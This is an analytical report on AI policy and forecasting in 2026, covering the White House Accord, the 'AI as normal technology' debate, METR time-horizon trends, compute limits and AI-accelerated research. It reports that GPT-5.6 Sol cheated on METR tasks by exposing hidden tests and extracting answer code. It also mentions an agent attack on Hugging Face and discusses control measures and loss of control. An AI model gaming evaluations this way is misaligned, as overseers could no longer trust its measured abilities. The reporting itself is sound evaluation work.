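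That unpredictability worries some opponents of regulation as much as new laws do. In a Cato Institute post, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. A company that fears arbitrary punishment may change its models' outputs to please officials.

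Cato's November proposals are meant to limit that power. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, calls for a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, a requirement that the government argue for shutdowns before a judge, and limits on executive power. He expects the new Congress to want heavy-handed rules and sees Trump's veto as a chance to pass lighter ones. Cato therefore wants legislation too, but much of it would bind the government. Cato's position is more consistent than the administration's, because a company can't plan around officials who promise restraint and then shut down its products. But a swarm of agents could do a lot of damage before a judge ruled, so the law would need a short-term emergency power for such cases.

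### The White House Accord

The administration's main response to the incidents of 2026 is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length. The signing date comes from a Reuters report on a later meeting between officials and the companies, published by CNA as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

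| What each company promised | First dates |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models in training and use, including for unintended hacking | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work | Companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

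The accord's best feature is its speed. If the companies keep to its dates, they will have outside auditors three months after signing, whereas Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step, and Huang said safety is how companies earn trust. Amodei also signed but called it only "a start".

Nothing formal enforces the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to meet regularly and develop standards, but they have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the findings. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Associated Press that Huang's conduct shows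 why Congress can't leave such companies to police themselves.

The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. That would give the accord some force, but the agency would first have to learn about the breach. If an auditor reports that a company's controls don't work, the board is supposed to have them fixed. If it does nothing, the public may never find out. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense" to turn its commitments into law later.

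## The case that change will be gradual

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades, no matter how quickly the models improve. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said AI would transform mental work as earlier technologies had transformed mechanical work. He and Kapoor call AI normal because they expect it to spread the way those technologies did, and because they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough.

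The argument doesn't depend on models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed some users that they might have misunderstood that view.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages, each with its own speed limits.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
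|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Costly errors, and knowledge that organisations never write down |
| Adoption | A person or organisation decides to use a product | Time to change habits and learn the product's risks |
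| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Reorganising workplaces, retraining staff and changing laws |

Progress can be very fast when a computer can run all the experiments. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That took more than two decades, because mistakes can kill people and developers could expand testing only a little at a time.

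Hospitals have good reason to adopt AI tools slowly, because a tool that does well in its developer's tests can fail in practice. Epic, a medical-records company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

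A working product may achieve little until its users reorganise around it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric power but kept the old layout. The gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring and training workers.

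*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, the essay could still be right. A better objection is that a capable AI could help a firm reorganise its work, which electricity couldn't do, so the delay may be shorter than it was for electricity. It probably won't be shorter everywhere, because testing a drug on patients takes time even if an AI designed the drug.

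### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI would end up in charge. They think the word "intelligence" muddles a debate that should be about power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools make them far more powerful. In the same way, people working with AI can stay ahead of AI working alone.

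On this account, people lose control of an AI in two steps. Its growing capability gives it power, and that power lets it escape human control. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen, so they try to give the AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can access. They borrow cybersecurity's principle of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what its task requires. They also suggest circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and designs that let people undo its actions. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking.

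They expect much of this to happen because of commercial pressure. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

The attack on Hugging Face fits poorly with this part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, but OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. The failure was a familiar one, though, and it supports the remedy Narayanan and Kapoor would prescribe, which is to isolate the agents better. It also counts against their assumption that companies will apply that remedy in time.

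They made two predictions that could prove them wrong. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion claim will be hard to settle. For example, they give little weight to an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

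### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on how dangerous AI is, so they want policies that would help no matter who turns out to be right. They refuse to choose policies by estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because there is no class of similar events and no precise model to base an estimate on. Christiano declines to give a probability for the same reason, but unlike them, he wants development to slow down.

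Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They think most of the measures would help under any forecast. These include incident reports, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They also support open-weight models, which spread AI's defensive uses and leave society less dependent on a few companies. They admit that open-weight models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

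They oppose what they call nonproliferation, or limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect enforcement to become steadily harsher. They also worry that if everyone relies on a few approved models, a flaw in one would expose many users at once, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

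*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, defends this policy against Derek Thompson, who shares its view of the economy but thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. The paper concedes that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. It proposes strengthening the likely targets instead. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get AI-assisted security testing, people who report software flaws would get rewards, and companies that make synthetic biological material would screen their orders better.

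They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it does any of the following:

- restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm
- restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of making law

The directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June seems to do all three. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would at least have the authority of Congress, but it would still be precautionary. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of the rest of the bill, since they support transparency, audits and incident reports.

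They share the Cato Institute's distrust of unilateral executive power, but they want much more from government than advocates of light regulation. They point out that meatpackers, steamboat operators and airlines once competed by cutting corners on safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. They favour similar rules for each sector that uses AI, along with stronger safety nets and perhaps taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. A review of their essay in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

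Resilience's main weakness is that it depends on institutions that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect to move slowly. If hospitals take many years to adopt AI, they may take just as long to adopt defences against it, while attackers can start at once. Central fixes help, since one company can repair a browser or an operating system for millions of users. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition won't be smooth by default and that the American government has so far done little to prepare. They think restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. That is a good argument for combining restrictions with resilience, at least until hospitals have adopted the defences they need.

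### Doubts about the models themselves

Other sceptics think today's methods lack something important. The statements below all predate METR's November report, so they don't show how these sceptics interpret the latest results.

LeCun's objection concerns how language models work. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed systems built around a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can plan. A language model learns to predict text, and he thinks that text alone teaches it too little about the physical world. In 2023 he added an argument about errors. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then for an answer of n tokens:

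chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Current agents run their code and fix it when it fails. A model with a 12-hour time horizon could hardly exist if errors accumulated as LeCun described. His point about planning in the physical world doesn't depend on the formula, and METR's software tasks provide little evidence about it.

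Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that human-level AI was about a decade away. He said that agents couldn't yet use a computer well enough or keep learning from what people told them, among other things. They had also been little help with his latest project, because they kept misunderstanding code that differed from what they had seen in training.

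He soon changed his view of coding agents considerably. In January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80% of it to agents. But better coding doesn't by itself give a model lasting memory. Patel had also treated the inability to keep learning as a major obstacle in 2025, though Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

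Marcus doubts that neural networks can be made reliable. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that they fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data and that developers should combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Models have improved greatly since then, which counts against the title. But a model with a higher average score can still be unreliable, as in GPT-5's uneven results on METR's two-hour tasks.

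This unreliability is also why Marcus wants regulation. In his Senate testimony of May 2023, he described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Competing companies were releasing such systems to millions of people, and he didn't trust them to police themselves. He proposed a review before release, which he compared to the one for new drugs, and monitoring afterward. He had also signed the pause letter that March. His case for regulation would hold even if AI stopped improving, because the faults he described would remain.

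### AI inside AI companies

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right even if LeCun, Karpathy and Marcus are all wrong, because their argument is about how slowly organisations change. Their argument is hardest to apply to AI companies, which can use a new model the day it finishes training, without having to sell it or wait for a customer's approval. Their employees understand the technology, and computers can score much of their work. Mint's opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts AI that solves hard mathematical problems with the chatbot at the writer's bank, which still can't sort out a funds transfer, and AI companies are closer to the mathematical case.

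According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI caused most of the acceleration.

Narayanan had addressed this case in September, after Anthropic published a chart showing how far AI had automated the company's research. He warned against assuming that delegating tasks to AI speeds up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, he wrote, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Individual researchers have become more productive, yet science as a whole has by most measures slowed down. If researchers all use similar models, their ideas may also become more alike.

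He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify precisely. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but essential, and this would limit the overall speed. A standard formula for partly automated work shows by how much. If people do a share h of the original work at their old pace and AI does the rest s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

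If people keep 20% of the work and AI does the rest ten times faster, research becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster, so Narayanan is right that a human bottleneck limits acceleration. But the limit rises to 20 times if the human share falls to 5%, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to reduce that share.

METR's findings give Narayanan some support. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, but the pace of improvement rose only 1.9-fold. The two figures cover different periods, and the first comes from informal polls, but the gap between them is what he would expect. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

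His position has changed since 2025. The original essay said that its argument for slow effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun even in software.

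His view of regulation has changed more. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought regulators were right to concentrate on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. By September 2026 Narayanan thought the human bottleneck was essential for keeping control, and warned that fully automated self-improvement could remove it. He called such self-improvement a much more important and more practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. His position is now close to Amodei's proposal for a waiting period and ARI's proposal for quarterly reports on automated research.

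## Whether the measured trends can continue for five years

Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index have both risen steeply since 2023. Projecting either trend to 2031 depends on which years are used to estimate it, and on whether developers can keep getting the chips, electricity and money that drive it.

### How fast time horizons have doubled

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
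| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Timothy B. Lee gives the first five horizons, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the last. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months.

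Estimates based on many models also depend on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but in March it corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses values in between. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because METR's revised tasks gave a faster trend and partly because newly tested models had followed it.

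Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans have little effect on the trend. METR treats the average human time for a task as exact, even when few people or none finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons are much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual gap between testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because an error that inflates every human time by the same factor also inflates every model's horizon by that factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged.

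An error that grew with task difficulty would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not check whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human sample is very small and biased towards METR's own peers. This is a good reason to distrust any particular number of hours, but a weaker reason to doubt that horizons are growing exponentially.

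### Whether progress has sped up

The ECI has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 150. A single score doesn't show how a model's performance differs between fields. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but its 164 on software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

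Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They fitted each curve to data from the earlier AI models only, compared its predictions for the next six months with the actual results, then added another model and repeated the process.

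Progress on the first three measures had clearly sped up. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Developers have not been training models for its format, which allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

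Several of the curves that keep steepening predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. Their forecasts differ little over six months but are very different over five years. If the pair of lines is right, AI progress sped up because of one change in method around 2024, and developers would need another such change to speed it up again. If a steepening curve is right, progress will keep accelerating without another such change.

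The data can't rule out a slowdown either. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Claude Mythos Preview at first looked like a second acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. He added that no company can make every model five times larger than the last.

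Todd predicted that if the acceleration was real, Mythos would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts METR's eventual figure at about four hours. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had managed about one hour, so four hours was still well above the trend, though less than Todd had predicted.

### Five years on paper

The growth formula used earlier for legislative delays applies equally to a period of 60 months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, it gives these 50% horizons for February 2031:

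| Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon in hours | In working time, at 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 | 384 | 2.3 months |
| 7 months | 8.6 | About 4,600 | 2.3 years |
| 4 months | 15 | About 393,000 | Nearly 200 years |
| 3 months | 20 | About 12.6 million | About 6,300 years |

The 12-month row is hypothetical and slower than any of the estimates above. The other three rows are close to published estimates, and their results differ by a factor of more than 2,700.

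The starting point matters less than the doubling time. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which becomes one to about 12.6 working years after five years of doubling every seven months. That factor of 13 stays the same however far ahead one projects, whereas the gap between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time reaches a factor of 86 after five years and keeps growing. Even a 10% error, the amount by which ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved, would be serious over five years. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 620 working years, and one of 4.4 months gives about 76.

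It is also unclear what a horizon of 200 working years would mean. METR measures a task by how long it takes one skilled person, and nobody works for 200 years. Teams do projects of that size by dividing them up, but METR counts only coherent tasks that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By its definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Some 200-year projects, such as designing a new operating system, are coherent in this sense. But METR would have to estimate how long one person would take, and the estimate would depend heavily on how much time it allowed for coordination.

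Todd reports that many people expect horizons eventually to grow faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on his post doubts this, because a junior programmer who handles multi-week tasks well can't necessarily direct a project that runs for years. If the commenter is right, the longest tasks require skills that shorter ones don't test, and growth could slow before models can complete them.

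At 14 to 16 points a year, the ECI would rise by 70 to 80 points in five years, compared with about 40 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so this pace would mean a doubling about every four months. That agrees with Kokotajlo's estimate, but it is hardly independent evidence, because both measures come from the same models and rely heavily on programming tests.

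A gain of 70 points would also exhaust today's benchmarks. If a current model scores 5% on a test that separates weak models from strong ones as gradually as WeirdML does, a model 70 points stronger would score 93% by Epoch AI's formula. On a steeper test, the score would rise from 5% to almost 100%. The ECI of 2031 will therefore have to rely on new tests.

### The tests are running out

METR is already running short of tasks hard enough to test the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Weeks later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated". The Decoder notes that only 5 of the set's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR considers any horizon above that length unreliable. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails. When only a handful of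 tasks are hard enough, one lucky success can add many hours to the model's measured horizon.

How the testers treat cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the three horizons that METR calculated:

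- 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, which is METR's usual rule
- 71 hours if METR discards them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. At a four-month doubling time, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 18 months of progress. METR's usual rule is sensible, because a customer who asks for working software doesn't want a program that only passes the tests. But the rule may understate what the model could do without cheating, and discarding the attempts leaves too few long tasks for a precise measurement.

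Harder tests are appearing. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one in November that covers chip design, law, biology and eight other fields. The best model scores 12%, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. But a new benchmark can't extend an old trend until testers have also run older models on it, and most of those would score close to zero.

Kinniment and colleagues addressed the problem in METR's November update, which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. When METR had them design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people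 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Most benchmarks use tasks whose results a computer can check, which is a bigger difficulty for a five-year forecast than the shortage of long tasks. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best on the same kind of task, so the trends describe the fields where progress should be easiest. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own study, in which all three measures that accelerated were mostly about mathematics and programming. Even in those fields, a higher score isn't always a better product. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

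### Chips, power, data and money

In 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reported growth rates that together would increase effective compute about tenfold a year, or 100,000-fold in five years. Most of that increase would come from buying more and better chips. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms still became 2.5 times more efficient each year, the five-year gain would be only about 100-fold.

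In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined what might stop training compute from growing fourfold a year and estimated the largest training run each constraint would allow by 2030. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
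| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's training used, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimate concerns engineering feasibility and does not predict that anyone would pay for such a run. It also ends a year before the five-year forecasts.

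Power is the tightest of these limits. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, projected that the largest training run would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Most of the projected range exceeds what Epoch AI expected at a single site, so developers would probably have to split training between several sites linked by very fast connections.

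Epoch AI thought the main bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Rental prices suggest that chips are already scarce. Todd wrote in the spring that the price of renting computing power had historically fallen about 30% a year, but had just risen 30% in four months. An Nvidia H100 cost about $2 an hour. Higher prices make new factories more profitable, so the shortage may slowly correct itself.

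It is harder to judge whether there will be enough data. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can add images, video and AI-written text. Reinforcement learning also needs less human writing, since a model can attempt a problem many times while a program marks the results. This helps most with mathematics and code. A shortage of human text would do more harm in fields where a program can't mark the results, and today's benchmarks would also be slowest to reveal the harm there.

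The limit set by revenue is easier to calculate. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If the industry earned $100 billion this year and grew at the slowest of those rates, in five years it would earn about $34 trillion a year, roughly as much as the American economy now produces. Revenue growth must therefore slow well before 2031 unless AI transforms the economy. Spending on chips can't outgrow revenue for long, though investors can cover the gap for a few years, as they do now.

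If growth in compute slows, algorithmic progress may slow too, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled this possibility in 2025. Training compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. If better algorithms come from experiments that need ever more compute, growth in time horizons slows in proportion to growth in compute, and milestones arrive years later than they would if the past trend continued. That assumption may be too strict, because METR is confident, according to The Indian Express, that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

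### Ord's argument for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027, even if spending continues. He thinks recent gains have come largely from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers could expand both very quickly because each started from almost nothing.

That pace can't last. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computation used to train a model, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's overall supply of chips.

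Ord also thinks reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to use computing resources. From OpenAI's published charts for o1, he estimated that it would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from using 100 times more computation when the model answers. But with longer answers, the developer or customer pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model.

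Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that Ord's argument confuses the cost of completing a task with the cost relative to the person the AI replaces, which is the one that matters. A model will naturally use more computation on a ten-hour task than on a ten-minute one, just as a person would charge more for it. Todd estimates that an AI can do a one-hour coding task for $0.30 when a person would charge $30, so the AI would still be far cheaper even if it used ten times as much computation.

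OpenAI's perplexity figures, published in November, show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz points out. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must therefore have come from later training and from reasoning, as Ord believed. But the figures also show that pretraining has improved considerably since GPT-5.3. That counts against Ord's view of future progress, because it gives developers another source of gains just as he expects reinforcement learning to become expensive. Ord suspects that the pattern in the figures is partly a measurement error, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

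His argument about costs is sound and makes the four-month doubling time a poor basis for a forecast to 2031, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop. Suppose horizons keep doubling every four months until February 2028 and then double only once a year, a slower rate than any METR has recorded. They would double six times in the first two years and three times in the next three, a 512-fold increase. By 2031 the best models would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about three working years.

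## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Any forecast in which progress slows after 2028 could be far too low if AI systems take over designing their successors, because each new model might then speed up development of the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

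### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and they improve the software further. Two numbers determine what happens each time the software becomes twice as good:

- *s*, the factor by which research speeds up
- *d*, the factor by which the next doubling takes more work, since researchers find the easy improvements first

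Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ s

Progress accelerates if *s* is greater than *d*, and slows if *s* is smaller. If twice as many researchers got twice as much done, *s* would be 2. It is probably lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

In the table, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, and the first takes a year.

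| Doubling | s = 1.8 | s = 1.2 | s = 1 (research never speeds up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Third | 8.3 | 18.8 | 27 |
| Fourth | 6.9 | 23.4 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 5.8 | 29.3 | 60.8 |
| **All five** | **43 months** | **98 months** | **158 months** |

With *s* at 1.8, the loop sustains itself. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within six years, so *s* must eventually fall or *d* must rise, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

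With *s* at 1.2, AI still cuts the time for five doublings from about 13 years to 8, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Evidence that AI has made research faster is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating. Stronger evidence would be a pace that kept rising while the company's staff and chips stayed the same. Real companies keep adding staff and chips, which can speed up progress even when *s* is below *d* and makes both numbers hard to estimate.

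### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

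Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, headcounts, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them.

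METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The index also has no natural unit, so whether a ten-point gain by a strong model equals a ten-point gain by a weak one depends on assumptions about how hard the tests are. When METR varied its assumption about the distribution of difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including every developer's models gave an estimate of 1.4.

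Unreleased models made an important difference. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with that model, gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. They at least make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

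Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed. The staff had also seen evidence besides the benchmarks, much of which they could not publish.

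### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

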